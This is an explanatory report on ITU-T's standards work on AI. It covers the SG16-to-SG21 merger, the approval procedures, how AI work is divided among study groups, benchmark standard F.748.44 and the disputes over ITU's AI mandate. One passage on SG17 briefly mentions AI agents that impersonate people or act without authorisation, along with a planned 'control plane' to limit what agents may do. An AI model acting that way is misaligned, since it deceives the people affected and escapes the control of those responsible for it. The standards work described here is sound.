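# ITU-T Study Group 16 and ITU's role in AI standards and UN governance

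## Study Group 16, its successor and how ITU-T makes standards

For nearly three decades, Study Group 16 (SG16) was the committee that wrote multimedia standards for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. These standards covered video compression, conferencing, television over the internet and, towards the end, applications of artificial intelligence. Study Group 21 (SG21) replaced it in January 2025 and also took over the cable television standards of a smaller committee, Study Group 9 (SG9). Documents from before 2025 therefore refer to SG16 for AI work that now belongs to SG21.

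ITU's AI standards have drawn attention outside the telecommunications industry because governments have begun to look to UN bodies for help in agreeing on AI. In September 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation and AI that calls for AI standards, and ITU is among the organisations responding. How much ITU's standards can achieve depends partly on its rules about who can propose or stop a standard and whether anyone has to follow it.

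### Sectors, members and governing bodies

ITU has three sectors. The radiocommunication sector (ITU-R) manages radio spectrum and satellite orbits, the development sector (ITU-D) helps poorer countries build and use networks, and the standardization sector (ITU-T) writes technical standards, which it calls Recommendations. States belong to ITU as Member States, companies and other organisations can join as Sector Members or Associates, and universities can join as Academia. ITU (2024) invites all four classes to contribute to Recommendations.

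Company employees hold many of the senior posts. The chair of SG21, Noah Luo, works for Huawei, and the vice-chairs that ITU (2025) listed after the group's first meeting include employees of Nokia, Ericsson and the Japanese operator KDDI, as well as officials from Britain, India and Kenya.

Three bodies oversee the engineers' work, and in each of them governments either make the final decisions or have a large influence. The Plenipotentiary Conference, ITU's highest decision-making body, meets every four years, most recently in Doha in November 2026. It adopts the general rules for ITU's meetings and sets the limits on spending. The World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly (WTSA) governs only ITU-T and also meets every four years. Under Resolution 1, which contains the rules of procedure that ITU still applies (ITU, 2022), WTSA creates and closes study groups, gives each its topics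 and appoints the chairs. Between assemblies, the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group (TSAG) meets at least once a year to review priorities and decide who does what. TSAG's role is more than advisory, because the version of Resolution 2 published after the last assembly (ITU, 2024) lets it restructure study groups without waiting for the next one.

Study groups draft the standards. A focus group is a temporary body that explores a subject before a study group is ready to standardise it, and its results are not binding. When ITU's focus group on the metaverse finished in 2024, TSAG distributed its documents among the study groups and told them they could start work on the material at their own discretion. The allocation "does not constitute a request from TSAG", according to ITU's *Report of the meeting of WP2/TSAG* (2024). SG16 was the parent of focus groups on AI for health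 and AI for automated driving, and ITU listed both as closed by December 2024. SG21 now has a focus group on embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body such as a robot), which held its third meeting in Hangzhou in October 2026, according to the calendar on ITU's *SG21* homepage.

### From a contribution to a Recommendation

A standard starts with a contribution, a written proposal that a member sends to a study group meeting. The proposal has to fit under a Question, ITU's term for a defined area of study that should lead to one or more Recommendations. If no Question fits, members can ask for a new one. The meeting must reach consensus on it, normally at least four members must commit people or other support, and TSAG checks the text for overlap with other groups. A new Question with policy or regulatory implications also goes to all Member States for two months, and 70 per cent of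 those replying must approve.

Within a Question, the group opens a work item for each document it plans to write. For example, a draft on how to test AI agents that run on large pre-trained models carried the working label F.TE-AIA while an editor and the other experts revised it. In January 2025 SG21 judged it mature, and it received the number F.748.46. A mature draft can then follow either of two routes.

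Most draft Recommendations go through the alternative approval process (AAP). The study group gives its "consent", which means only that the text is ready for final review. The director of ITU-T's secretariat then posts the draft online for a four-week "last call", in which Member States and Sector Members can comment. If nobody raises anything beyond typographical errors, the draft becomes a Recommendation after the four weeks without another meeting. Otherwise, the experts work through the comments and either post a revised text for another three weeks or take it to the next study group meeting.

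Participants at that meeting first try to reach a decision that nobody opposes. If they can't, the Recommendation still passes unless more than one Member State present opposes it (ITU, 2023). A single government therefore cannot veto a text on technical grounds, but it can stop approval by this route at that meeting by declaring that the text has policy or regulatory implications. The current edition of the procedure, which ITU approved in January 2024, keeps this process unchanged (ITU, 2024).

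The traditional approval process (TAP) exists for texts with such implications, or whose scope is in doubt. Tariffs are the standard case, and ITU has recently used TAP for Recommendations on data-service tariffs and licence fees. A meeting can move a draft from one route to the other by consensus. Under TAP the study group "determines" that a draft is mature, and the following steps take months:

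- The director announces the plan to seek approval, at least three months before the meeting that will decide.
- Member States, and only they, say whether the study group may consider approval. At least 70 per cent of the replies must be in favour; silence from everyone counts as permission.
- Members receive the text in ITU's official languages at least a month ahead.
- At the meeting the Member State delegations must approve without opposition. A delegation can put a reservation on record, abstain, or ask for up to four weeks to make up its mind.

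Under this procedure, a single state can block approval. Two of SG21's drafts on generative AI went through it in January 2025, while its drafts on AI agents and on benchmarks for large models went through the faster one. The group's AI work therefore includes both technical and political subjects.

According to ITU's *Standards approval*, approval under AAP takes two months on average and about five weeks at minimum, compared with roughly four years to approve and publish a standard until the mid-1990s. ITU introduced AAP in 2001 and estimates that it cut the time by 80 to 90 per cent. The two-month average excludes drafting, which takes place before consent.

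A Recommendation has the same status under both routes, and neither makes it compulsory. Resolution 1 defines a Recommendation as an answer to a Question, one that may offer guidance, "describe a preferred method or proposed solution" or recommend a procedure. A delegation that does not block a text agrees only that ITU may publish it. Approval does not commit countries to write the text into national law or companies to implement it. Legal force must come from another source, such as a regulator's licence conditions, a purchasing contract or a treaty. The International Telecommunication Regulations, for instance, refer to some Recommendations. ITU also does not guarantee that a Recommendation is free to use. It warns implementers that a Recommendation may involve patents and takes no position on their validity.

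Voluntary standards can still be hard to avoid. Manufacturers follow the standards for common video formats because a phone that cannot decode those formats is a poor product. SG16 became known for standards of this kind.

### What SG16 worked on

ITU dates SG16's creation to 1996 in the mandate of SG21 and to 1997 in the history in *Multimedia & digital technologies*, probably because the 1996 assembly set up the group and its first study period began the next year. SG16 absorbed Study Group 14 and parts of Study Groups 1 and 15, including the studies of multimedia services that Study Group 1 had begun.

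Study Group 16's best-known products are the video compression standards H.264, H.265 and H.266, which streaming services, broadcasters and conferencing systems use. It developed image-coding standards, including JPEG 2000, with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and wrote standards for safe listening with the World Health Organization. Its remit had widened by the 2017–2021 study period, when ITU's *Study Group 16 at a glance (2017-2021)* described it as the lead group for multimedia coding, accessibility for people with disabilities, human factors, communications for intelligent transport and e-health. A lead study group coordinates work on its subject across all the other study groups.

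AI entered SG16's work through its own Question, 5/16 on AI-enabled multimedia applications, which was part of the programme by the final study period of 2022–2024. It passed to SG21 as Question 5/21 under the same title. The Question covers more than "multimedia" suggests. The drafts that SG21 took over in January 2025 deal with digital humans and the detection of driver behaviour, but also with code generation, automated office processes and ways to compress AI models. Sixteen of the 43 drafts that received consent at the January meeting came from this Question. The formal mandate is worded more narrowly, as the use of AI and other technologies to enhance multimedia and broadband services.

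### The merger with SG9

SG9 dated from 1993 and covered cable television, including the cable modems that also bring broadband into homes. Other members had been trying to abolish it for years. In 2016, regional groups from Europe, Africa, the Arab states and the former Soviet Union, along with the United States, proposed closing it and moving its work elsewhere, and several of them suggested SG15 or SG16 (ITU Association of Japan, 2016). ITU-T had just added a study group on the internet of things, and some members wanted fewer groups for efficiency. The Asia-Pacific states opposed the closure. That July, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2016) filed a *Proposal on maintaining current ITU-T Study Group structure*, and members did not reach a consensus.

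The idea came back before the next assembly, when the director of ITU-T's secretariat suggested merging SG9 with SG16. China, Russia, Japan and the Asia-Pacific group wanted to keep SG9, according to a comparison of restructuring proposals that ITU (2021) compiled in January 2021. Members settled for an action plan in 2022, and ITU (2022) promised a review "based on empirical analysis" with a view to changes at WTSA-24, the assembly due in New Delhi in 2024.

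Japan then changed its position. On 9 January 2024 it submitted a new *Proposal on ITU-T study group restructuring* (2024), this time to merge SG9 and SG16. Japan was well placed to propose this because SG9's chair, Satoshi Miyaji, came from the Japanese operator KDDI. ITU's *Report of the Rapporteur Group on Work Programme and Restructuring* (2024) also records contributions on restructuring from South Korea and from twelve Arab and African states at the same TSAG meeting. All three contributions had wide support, and TSAG reached a broad consensus to combine the two groups. It asked the other study groups not to interfere with the merger.

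After the meeting, TSAG sent the two groups a message suggesting two joint leadership meetings before the summer (ITU, 2024). The groups set up a joint management team, which held four preparatory meetings before reporting to TSAG in July. The team cautiously planned the new body as a "concatenation" of the old ones, with their Questions placed side by side and merged later. Only the Questions on coordination and on accessibility, which both groups had, were merged immediately.

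TSAG agreed to the plan and to a title, "Technologies for multimedia, content delivery and cable television", but left the group's number to the assembly. Delegates had suggested 7, 9, 16 and 24. The sharper disagreement was over whether an engineering body should deal with the ethics of AI at all. The draft guidance for the new group said it would take into account "societal and ethical aspects of intelligent applications". Russia objected that such aspects are outside ITU-T's remit, and TSAG forwarded the text to the assembly in New Delhi with that sentence marked as contentious.

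WTSA-24 met from 15 to 24 October 2024, and its plenary approved the merger, which created SG21. The Asia-Pacific Telecommunity, the regional body that had once defended SG9, noted the approval in its list of proposals. Its members had adopted the change as a common position (APT, 2024).

Supporters gave two reasons. Miyaji (2024), in *Overview of ITU-T Study Group 9 during the Study Period 2022-2024*, pointed to technology trends that had made cable television and multimedia more relevant to each other, which is plausible when television arrives over the same internet connection as everything else. The other reason was efficiency. In the opening remarks at the January TSAG meeting, a speaker hoped for a "more productive and efficient structure" (ITU, 2024). SG9's small size probably mattered too. Its May 2023 meeting in Bangalore drew 69 participants from 18 countries (ITU, 2023). Participation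 had still grown by half since 2013–2016, from 43 to 65, according to Miyaji.

SG21 first met in Geneva from 13 to 24 January 2025, with 499 participants from 39 countries. The meeting shared its venue and some of its dates with SC 29, the ISO/IEC committee on media coding, whose working groups include JPEG and MPEG. This is practical because the two organisations develop and publish many of these standards jointly. They held a joint workshop on the video format that should follow H.266, and the meeting completed the core of JPEG AI, an image format that uses machine learning for compression. SG21 also opened 67 new work items, 61 of them for draft Recommendations.

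SG21's working parties still largely follow the old division. Nine of SG9's Questions make up Working Party 1, and SG16's Questions fill the other three working parties, with AI in Working Party 3 alongside video coding and media authenticity. The group's chair described the merger as a one-year process that this first meeting completed (ITU, 2025). The meeting also set up an ad hoc group under Luo to propose a better arrangement of the Questions within about two years, in time for SG21 to prepare for the next assembly, WTSA-28.

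## How AI work is divided among the study groups

ITU-T has no study group for AI. When member states settled the groups' tasks in New Delhi in 2024, they let each group study AI within its own field, so the technology turns up in work on mobile networks, cybersecurity, smart cities and video. ITU's *Resolution 2* (2024) contains the division. It gives every study group a mandate, meaning the area in which the group can write Recommendations, and lists the subjects on which it is the lead study group. Four groups have the widest AI remits:

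| Study group | AI in its mandate | Lead role that names AI | Recent AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SG13, future networks | Use of AI and machine learning in future networks | Yes | AI standardization roadmap; AI agents in telecom networks |
| SG17, security | Securing AI systems; AI as a security tool; threats from generative AI | None | Security and identity of AI agents |
| SG20, Internet of Things and smart cities | AI in connected devices and city services | None | AI for smart cities |
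| SG21, multimedia | AI to enhance multimedia and broadband services | None | JPEG AI; embodied AI; benchmarks for foundation models |

Several other groups have smaller AI tasks. The environment group, SG5, has a new standard for assessing the environmental impact of AI systems, and SG12 works on ways to assess the quality of speech that AI software has compressed or cleaned of noise.

A study group's lead roles don't show how much AI work it does. SG13 leads on "artificial intelligence, including machine learning for future networks", and no other group has a lead role that mentions AI. SG21 has nine lead roles, among them digital culture and the multimedia aspects of digital health. Yet the secretary-general credited SG21 with more than 150 AI-related Recommendations in ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), written for the council that governs ITU between Plenipotentiary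 Conferences. ITU as a whole counted over 470 AI standards and related publications, finished or in progress. The two totals may not cover the same kinds of document, but SG21's share is clearly large. Much of SG21's share probably dates from SG16's time, since SG21 was only fourteen months old at that point.

Before the assembly, the secretariat compiled the study groups' and TSAG's proposed changes to ITU's *Resolution 2* (2024). The proposals included no AI lead role for the merged group, so SG21 did not lose an AI role in the merger. They also included the sentence on the ethics of AI to which Russia had objected. Member states left that sentence out of the final text but kept a milder instruction that SG21's AI work should take account of "responsible/trustworthy/explainable AI principles".

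### What a lead role gives a group

The assembly told TSAG to find out whether lead roles work. According to ITU (2026), the study groups seemed to understand the concept differently, which caused some of the trouble between them. TSAG answered in January 2026 with a liaison statement, a formal letter between ITU groups. Under ITU's *LS/o on lead study group concept and coordination mechanisms* (2026), a lead group organises coordination "without authoritative power over the other SGs". It calls meetings, manages the timetable and works out with the other groups how their Recommendations fit together. Every group can still write Recommendations within its own mandate, so SG13 cannot stop SG21 from standardising AI.

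SG21 had already told TSAG that lead roles achieve little. In ITU's *LS/i/r on lead study group concept (reply to TSAG-LS4)* (2025), it agreed that a lead role makes a group more visible and can attract contributions. But it said that work goes ahead wherever members send proposals, and that a lead role does not always prevent another group from starting on the same subject. SG21 also complained about the time TSAG and the assembly spend negotiating the roles. Weak lead roles benefit SG21, because a strong one would give SG13 a say over its AI work.

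TSAG now wants each study group to hold no more than four or five lead roles, which would require SG21 to give up about half of its own. It also wants short role descriptions that avoid "including" and "such as", because these words create ambiguity. SG13's AI role, for example, can be read as covering all AI or only AI in networks. By mid-September 2026, nine of the ten study groups had replied to TSAG, and ITU had set the deadline for January 2027. The next assembly will therefore decide on any new wording.

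### What the groups produce

SG13 mostly deals with AI inside telecom networks. One of its Recommendations, Y.3192, covers using AI to adjust network quality automatically to customers' needs (ITU, 2026). SG13's AI standardization roadmap is broader. It catalogues published and in-progress AI standards from ITU-T and other organisations so that experts can see gaps and duplication. SG13 is also writing a framework for benchmarking generative AI in telecoms.

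SG17's AI programme has grown quickly. In November 2025, South Korea drafted terms of reference for a new Question on AI, *Proposal for ToR of new Question (Q16/17)* (2025). SG17 prepared the text the next month, and TSAG adopted it in January 2026. In April, ITU (2026) announced that every member state that replied to the consultation had approved it. Question 16 covers attacks on AI systems, the use of AI for defence, criminal misuse of AI, and security risks that arise when hospitals, banks or factories adopt AI. One of its tasks is to design a "control plane" for AI agents, which are programs that plan and act with little supervision. The control plane would decide, according to context, what an agent may do.

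SG17 handles agent identity under a different Question, number 10, whose experts are working on how to identify an agent, link it to the person or company responsible for it, and withdraw its permissions. ITU's *Executive Summary* (2026) of SG17's June meeting lists 71 new work items, 18 of them under Question 16. They include security guidelines for systems that coordinate several agents and a study of vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, a framework for running agents.

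SG17 also set up a Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI, which ITU announced at its AI for Good summit in July. According to Advanced Television's *ITU launches initiative to build trust in AI behaviour* (2026), the group was created partly in response to agents that impersonate people or organisations and agents that act without authorisation. CADE's *ITU launches focus group on trust and identity for autonomous AI agents* reports that the group will draft common terms and frameworks for identity, security benchmarks, and a roadmap for later standards. It planned its first meeting for November 2026 in Paris. In *AI for Good 2026*, Onoe (2026), the director of ITU-T's secretariat, said the work was urgent because automated traffic now makes up more than half of all internet traffic.

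SG20's output is harder to identify, since the secretary-general's report to the council has only a phrase on its work on AI for smart cities. A related ITU activity, the United for Smart Sustainable Cities initiative, has a group studying whether AI agents and new sources of data could make measures of city performance more accurate and timely.

SG21's AI work ranges from mature engineering, such as JPEG AI, to barely settled subjects, such as embodied AI. It develops JPEG AI with ISO and IEC, and continued with the other parts after completing the core. For embodied AI systems, it has a new standard and a focus group that already existed when the secretary-general reported to the council in March 2026.

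### How the groups handle overlaps

AI agents fall under the mandates of several study groups. SG13 has started work on the requirements for offering agents as a cloud service, SG17 is working on their security and identity, and SG21 has written a Recommendation on testing them. These efforts can complement each other, because a company that runs agents needs all three. But confirming that they do requires comparing the drafts, and ITU-T has several ways to get the groups to do so.

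Liaison statements are the simplest way for study groups to coordinate. On 27 February 2026, SG13 sent one to SG17, SG20, SG21 and several outside bodies about its work on agents as a service, according to ITU. Groups send many of these letters. SG21 alone produced 79 at its first meeting, according to ITU, and it considers them effective because they often contain specific requests. Recipients cannot veto the work, however. Under TSAG's guidance, when it is unclear whether a proposal fits a group's mandate, that group's management team decides. If the team accepts the work, it then informs the other groups.

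Resolution 2 also encourages study groups to meet at the same place and time. SG20 and SG21 did this in Geneva in January 2025 and held a joint session on the metaverse. The session led to a joint proposal for a joint coordination activity (JCA), which brings together representatives of several groups and outside organisations. A JCA can compare work programmes and report duplication, but it does not write Recommendations and cannot give orders to a study group.

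A JCA on AI and machine learning already existed under SG13. It had produced a glossary and a roadmap of machine-learning standards, but its terms of reference focused on future networks. In September 2025 it proposed to cover all of ITU-T's AI work and to report to TSAG. SG13 agreed and forwarded the request in ITU's *LS/i on revision of JCA-AI/ML ToR and the name* (2025). The renamed JCA-AI plans to keep a register of AI work items from every study group and to invite vice-chairs from SG13, SG17, SG20 and SG21. It also wants to meet during the study groups' meetings, when the experts are already there.

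TSAG's working party on the work programme accepted the change in January 2026, according to ITU's *Draft report of the meeting of WP2/TSAG* (2026). This was an exception, because at the same meeting the working party told several other JCAs to start handing their tasks to study groups. The United States asked TSAG to create no more JCAs and to leave coordination to lead groups. JCA-AI's two-year term still runs from May 2025, so TSAG will have to decide its future in 2027.

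If these methods fail, the groups' chairs try to settle the matter among themselves, and the working party steps in when they can't. It scheduled calls for May, August and December 2026, to be cancelled if no chair raised an issue. If needed, TSAG can also restructure groups between assemblies.

The best-documented recent dispute was about "trust", a word in the mandates of SG13, SG17 and SG20. The result affects who writes trust rules for AI agents, although the dispute was not formally about AI. The assembly had told the three groups to coordinate. TSAG created a joint correspondence group in May 2025 (ITU, 2025), then closed it in January 2026 and returned the issue to the chairs. SG20 then opposed a proposal to make SG17 the lead group on trust. Russia suggested asking member states for their views, since trust in connected devices is not the same as trust in general, but the meeting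 did not discuss a survey.

Under the working party's compromise, SG17 coordinates the discussion and reports back but has no lead role on trust, and SG13 and SG20 can continue with their own Recommendations. That June, SG17 created its focus group on AI agents, whose title includes "trust". TSAG had kept the groups talking but had not drawn a boundary between them, which was largely to be expected because no group has authority over another.

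### A worked example: F.748.44

In March 2025, ITU adopted Recommendation F.748.44 on benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents. A benchmark is a set of test tasks and scoring rules for comparing models. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that promoters of F.748.44 call it the first international standard of its kind.

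The standard belongs to SG21 because Resolution 2 assigns most of the F.700 series to that group. Like much of SG21's AI work, it is only loosely related to multimedia, and other groups also have an interest in it. SG11 is the lead group on test specifications for all technologies ITU-T studies. In June 2026, SG17 agreed a technical report with guidelines for benchmarking the security of foundation models.

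SG21 sent its drafts on benchmarks for large models through AAP, the faster route. SG17 has been more cautious with AI security and is putting its draft X.2211, on security requirements for AI systems, through the stricter TAP. Drafts can fail under TAP. At SG17's June meeting, one of the eleven drafts up for approval under that process, on digital watermarking, did not pass. Benchmarks may not be less political than security requirements, however, since a benchmark can include safety tests.

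F.748.44 became more important in July 2026, when an international initiative to build a testing system on it launched at the AI for Good summit. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-backed institute, leads the initiative, whose supporters describe the system as global public infrastructure for AI evaluation. To operate such a system, someone has to write or collect the test questions, choose the languages, decide which answers count as harmful, run the models and publish the scores. ITU's approval procedures apply to the text of the standard and do not by themselves settle these choices.

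### Who shapes the work

SG17 publishes unusually detailed figures on its contributions. It attributed 78.3 of the 221 contributions at its June 2026 meeting to South Korea and 72.6 to China, about two-thirds between them. Britain had 18.5, India 11 and the United States 1. The fractions presumably come from dividing joint proposals among countries. The figures cover every security topic, not only AI, and may not be typical of SG21, but they do show who does the drafting. SG17 accepted 71 of the 78 new work items that members proposed.

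Chinese institutions are also well represented in leadership. A Huawei employee chairs SG21, the embodied AI focus group has Chinese leaders, and CAICT runs the benchmark initiative. China's industry minister, Li Lecheng, opened one of the standards sessions at the July summit. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs SG17 and works for the American company Broadcom, complained there that Western executives no longer know what ITU is. He said of his Chinese colleagues that "they have planned it, they have organized themselves", as Stokel-Walker reported.

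One can see this as ordinary participation. ITU's study groups are open to members from every country, and a company that wants a different standard can join and propose one. South Korea contributed more than China to SG17's meeting and initiated the group's Question on AI security, but few people think South Korea has taken over the group. Large contributors also don't always get their way. At TSAG in January 2026, no other participant supported South Korea's paper proposing criteria for choosing lead study groups.

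Westerners also hold influential posts when they take part. Debora Comparin of the French company Thales chairs the focus group on AI agents, and SG17 lists a Huawei employee as her vice-chair. Thomas Wiegand, a German, chairs SG21's group on media authenticity, with vice-chairs from Huawei and the American company Dolby. Taddei values this mix, arguing in TelecomTV's *What's the point of the ITU in cybersecurity?* that the UN setting forces all parties to consider each other's perspective. He called this tough but a great example of consensus-building.

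The opposing argument is that open rules do little to balance a meeting if one side sends far more people and proposals. American companies that stay away cannot object to anything. Stokel-Walker adds that benchmarks are not neutral, because whoever writes them decides what counts as safe, capable or trustworthy. A government without its own AI laboratories might adopt an ITU test simply because it comes from the UN. If the test rewarded avoiding politically sensitive answers, which is a hypothetical example and not a known feature of F.748.44, a model could score well on "safety" for reasons that other countries would reject.

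The concern is more convincing for the testing system than for the Recommendation itself. Western countries can easily block a text at an AAP meeting if they send delegates, because it takes only two opposing governments. They would have less control over a platform that CAICT leads, unless they join the initiative or its organisers share decisions about the tests and publish them for others to check. F.748.44 is voluntary, and its influence will depend on whether regulators, buyers and AI companies use the results.

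## What member states have asked ITU to do on AI

Member states have instructed ITU on AI in three resolutions. The Plenipotentiary Conference adopted Resolution 214 for the whole organisation in Bucharest in 2022, and WTSA-24 adopted Resolution 101 for ITU-T in 2024. The development sector's conference adopted Resolution 91 in Baku in 2025, and ITU has applied it to planning affordable networks and to training.

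Resolution 214 combined a proposal from the United States and Canada with one from European governments, as the consultant Anthony Rutkowski recalled in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*. Canada and the United States' *Draft new resolution [CAN/USA-1]* (2022) proposed that ITU study how AI can make networks more efficient, extend networks to people who lack them and share information among its members. A separate clause kept all of ITU's AI work "within the mandate and core competencies of the Union". The two governments also listed fields that belong to other UN agencies, such as health and agriculture, and noted that the OECD, the G20 and UNESCO already had guidance on trustworthy AI, in effect asking ITU to work on the networks that AI needs and leave AI ethics to others.

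### The clauses of Resolution 101

The first two operative clauses of ITU's *Resolution 101* (2024) assign tasks to the study groups. Under the first, they are to "continue work on applying AI to telecommunications/ICTs" (information and communication technologies, which include most digital technology) when they write Recommendations, guidelines, best practices and assessment procedures. The clause's examples include network management, energy, reliability, security and the Internet of Things. By using the word "continue", the assembly approved work already under way rather than ordering a new programme. Under the second clause, study groups must periodically review their AI Recommendations and update them as the technology changes.

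The director of ITU-T's secretariat must keep members informed about this work, with particular attention to developing countries. The director, the secretary-general and the heads of the other two sectors must together support AI for Good, ITU's platform for practical uses of AI, and look for chances to cooperate on international standards. They must also give technical guidance to countries that want to implement AI standards in their networks.

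The assembly invites, but does not require, members to promote ITU-T's AI Recommendations, contribute to AI standards efforts more widely, take part in a working group of the ITU Council, and monitor what ITU does on AI.

Resolution 101 gives ITU-T no general mandate over AI safety or regulation. The study groups must act "within their mandates", so a group needs authority under Resolution 2 to take up a new subject. The title also limits the resolution to AI "in support of" telecommunications and ICTs, and the text doesn't mention regulation, governance or ethics. A study group could cite the resolution for a standard on AI that detects network faults, but a government could not use it to have ITU decide which AI models are safe to release.

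In practice these limits are fairly loose. An AI model is a digital technology, and most people reach it through a network, so almost any AI subject has some connection to ICTs. The study groups also judge borderline cases themselves. For example, the benchmark standard F.748.44 is for testing general-purpose models, not telecom equipment, but its supporters can cite the words "assessment procedures" and "services and applications" in Resolution 101.

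### What governments traded in New Delhi

Resolution 101 drew on three proposals, according to the Internet Society's *ITU World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly 2024 (WTSA-24)* (2024), an analysis by a non-profit that promotes an open internet. One came from Australia, Canada and the United States, another from the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT), and the third from the regional body of former Soviet states.

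The Asia-Pacific members proposed a resolution on AI safety. APT's *New Res (AI)* gives the title of a proposal, almost certainly theirs, for standards "to ensure Artificial Intelligence safety and trustworthiness in telecommunications/ICTs". China provided the lead contact, with help from India, Malaysia and Iran. The proposal covered only telecommunications and ICTs, but it would have given ITU-T the task of making AI safe. Because the term ICTs covers so much, that could have justified safety tests for many kinds of AI product. The Internet Society found that several proposals had sought a broad scope for AI standards, and that the adopted resolution limited it to AI in support of telecommunications and ICTs.

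The three Western sponsors largely got their way on scope, and the adopted title is almost identical to theirs. They had less success with the details, as a comparison with Australia, Canada and the United States' *Draft new resolution [AUS/CAN/USA-AI]* (2024) shows:

| Subject | Western draft | Adopted resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on study groups | "mandates and core competencies" | "mandates" |
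| Documents to write | Recommendations | Recommendations, guidelines, best practices and assessment procedures |
| Services covered | Multimedia services and applications | Services and applications |
| Other examples | Network operation, management and security | These, plus energy, reliability, the Internet of Things and others |
| Trustworthiness | Only in the title of a UN resolution | An aim for AI-enabled telecommunications, in the preamble |
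| AI for Good | Background information | A task for ITU's leadership |

It isn't clear from the texts which delegation asked for each change, but most of the changes gave ITU-T more freedom. Removing "core competencies", for instance, took away one argument against new work items. The Asia-Pacific members' idea of trustworthiness stayed in the final resolution, but their word "safety" doesn't appear anywhere in it.

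Trustworthiness is mentioned only in the preamble of Resolution 101, so ITU is not required to act on it. Governments still have reason to bargain over preambles because, as the Internet Society notes, members can cite them at later meetings to justify new work or as evidence that everyone agreed on a point. A study group that wants to write a standard on trustworthy AI in networks can therefore still cite the resolution in support.

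The New Delhi assembly also made two minor decisions involving AI. It revised Resolution 92, on mobile networks, so that SG13 studies AI as well as machine learning in those networks. It also asked the director to inform study groups about new technologies for disaster warning and relief, including AI.

### The 2026 dispute over Resolution 214

Governments filed six proposals on Resolution 214 for the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha, the first since they adopted the resolution. Rutkowski called five of them modest: one each from Australia and the African, Arab and European regional organisations, and one jointly from China, India and Viet Nam. The United States filed the sixth. According to Rutkowski in CircleID, it would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", delete references to shared concerns and prohibit ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation and ethics.

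Rutkowski identified the document as Addendum 10 to the US proposals. ITU's index, *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), includes an Addendum 10 posted on 25 October, two weeks before the conference, but it is the only addendum listed without a subject. The index confirms that the document exists, but the evidence for what it proposes is Rutkowski's summary. The title of his article suggests that he wanted to keep the existing wording.

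President Trump had already told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and announced that AI would now be called "super intelligence". Later speakers kept to "artificial intelligence", according to *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026). AFP's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reported that the new term was to apply to all US government communications and that Trump hoped other countries would adopt it. American diplomats at ITU were presumably following that policy.

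The ban on supporting AI governance would have mattered more than the name. Resolutions that the United States helped to write in 2022 and 2024 focused ITU on telecommunications but did not prohibit any activity. The ban would probably have affected the secretariat more than the study groups, because most of the groups' engineering work, such as image coding or network automation, could have continued. The secretariat supports national AI strategies and helps to run the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In October 2025 ITU also launched a training course in which participants draft five-year AI governance roadmaps, and the first session drew people from 33 countries.

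In its *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), the United States opposed any amendment to ITU's founding treaties, the Constitution and the Convention. It argued that the current texts are clear and flexible enough and that ITU needs stability. If adopted, this position would also have stopped other governments from adding AI to the treaties.

### What is known about the outcome in Doha

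The conference ended on 27 November. Of ITU's 194 member states, 179 attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, which contain the conference's decisions, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. The Final Acts cover many subjects besides AI, so the fact that 21 attending states did not sign is not evidence of a split over AI.

ITU posted the provisional Final Acts that day, but only authorised users can access them. Any new text of Resolution 214 is not yet public, so it is unclear whether governments accepted part of the US proposal.

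*Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reported that delegates agreed to promote "the secure and interoperable use of AI technologies", support international AI standards and best practices for more efficient and resilient ICTs, and help developing countries build AI skills. The published list of priorities uses "AI" throughout, which suggests that the renaming failed, although a press summary is weak evidence of what a legal text contains. The list does not mention AI governance, regulation or ethics, which would be consistent with a ban but also with governments keeping the old scope.

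Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) reported that governments had agreed to expand ITU's work on AI. This could mean more standards and training of the existing kind, without a wider mandate.

### How wide should the mandate be?

Much of the case for a narrow mandate comes from older disputes over the internet. Governments have the final say at ITU, but they share the running of the internet with engineers, companies, academics and civil society groups. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) argues that this shared arrangement works well and that ITU should not take over parts of it. The paper is mainly about the internet, but similar reasoning applies to AI standards, since ISO, IEC and many other organisations already write them. A wider role for ITU could duplicate their work or produce competing standards.

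Others worry about which governments would use the wider powers. Fiona Alexander, a former US telecommunications official, and Kevin Farmer predicted before the conference that authoritarian countries would try to start negotiations on a treaty setting global AI rules. Writing for the think tank CEPA, they compared this with ITU's 2012 conference in Dubai, where more than 50 countries rejected treaty changes that, in their view, would have given ITU control of the internet.

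Countries do not divide neatly into these two camps. Alexander and Farmer count Russia among the countries seeking a bigger ITU, but it was Russia that objected in 2024 to SG21 considering the ethics of AI. Members have also disagreed about ITU's priorities more generally. According to the RCC, the regional body of former Soviet states, talks on ITU's strategic plan for 2028–2031 stalled partly over whether to confine the plan to ITU's technical mandate and avoid spreading resources too thinly. The Council endorsed a revised draft in May 2026 and sent it to Doha.

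Supporters of a wider mandate can answer that the internet is a poor comparison because it already had working institutions when governments began to argue about ITU's role. Countries still disagree about who should set the rules for the most powerful AI systems. UN Secretary-General António Guterres used a farewell address to world leaders in September to call for "the responsible pacing of AI" and additional safeguards, Borenstein reported. If governments want to agree on such measures, they need somewhere to negotiate. Almost every country is a member of ITU and has one vote there, including countries with no AI companies to represent them in industry groups.

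This is a good argument for an intergovernmental forum but a weaker one for choosing ITU. A vote does not give a small telecoms ministry the expertise to judge a frontier model, and ITU's own experts mostly know about networks, media and security. Governments can also discuss AI elsewhere in the UN, including at the Global Dialogue. ITU's Recommendations would still be voluntary under a wider mandate.

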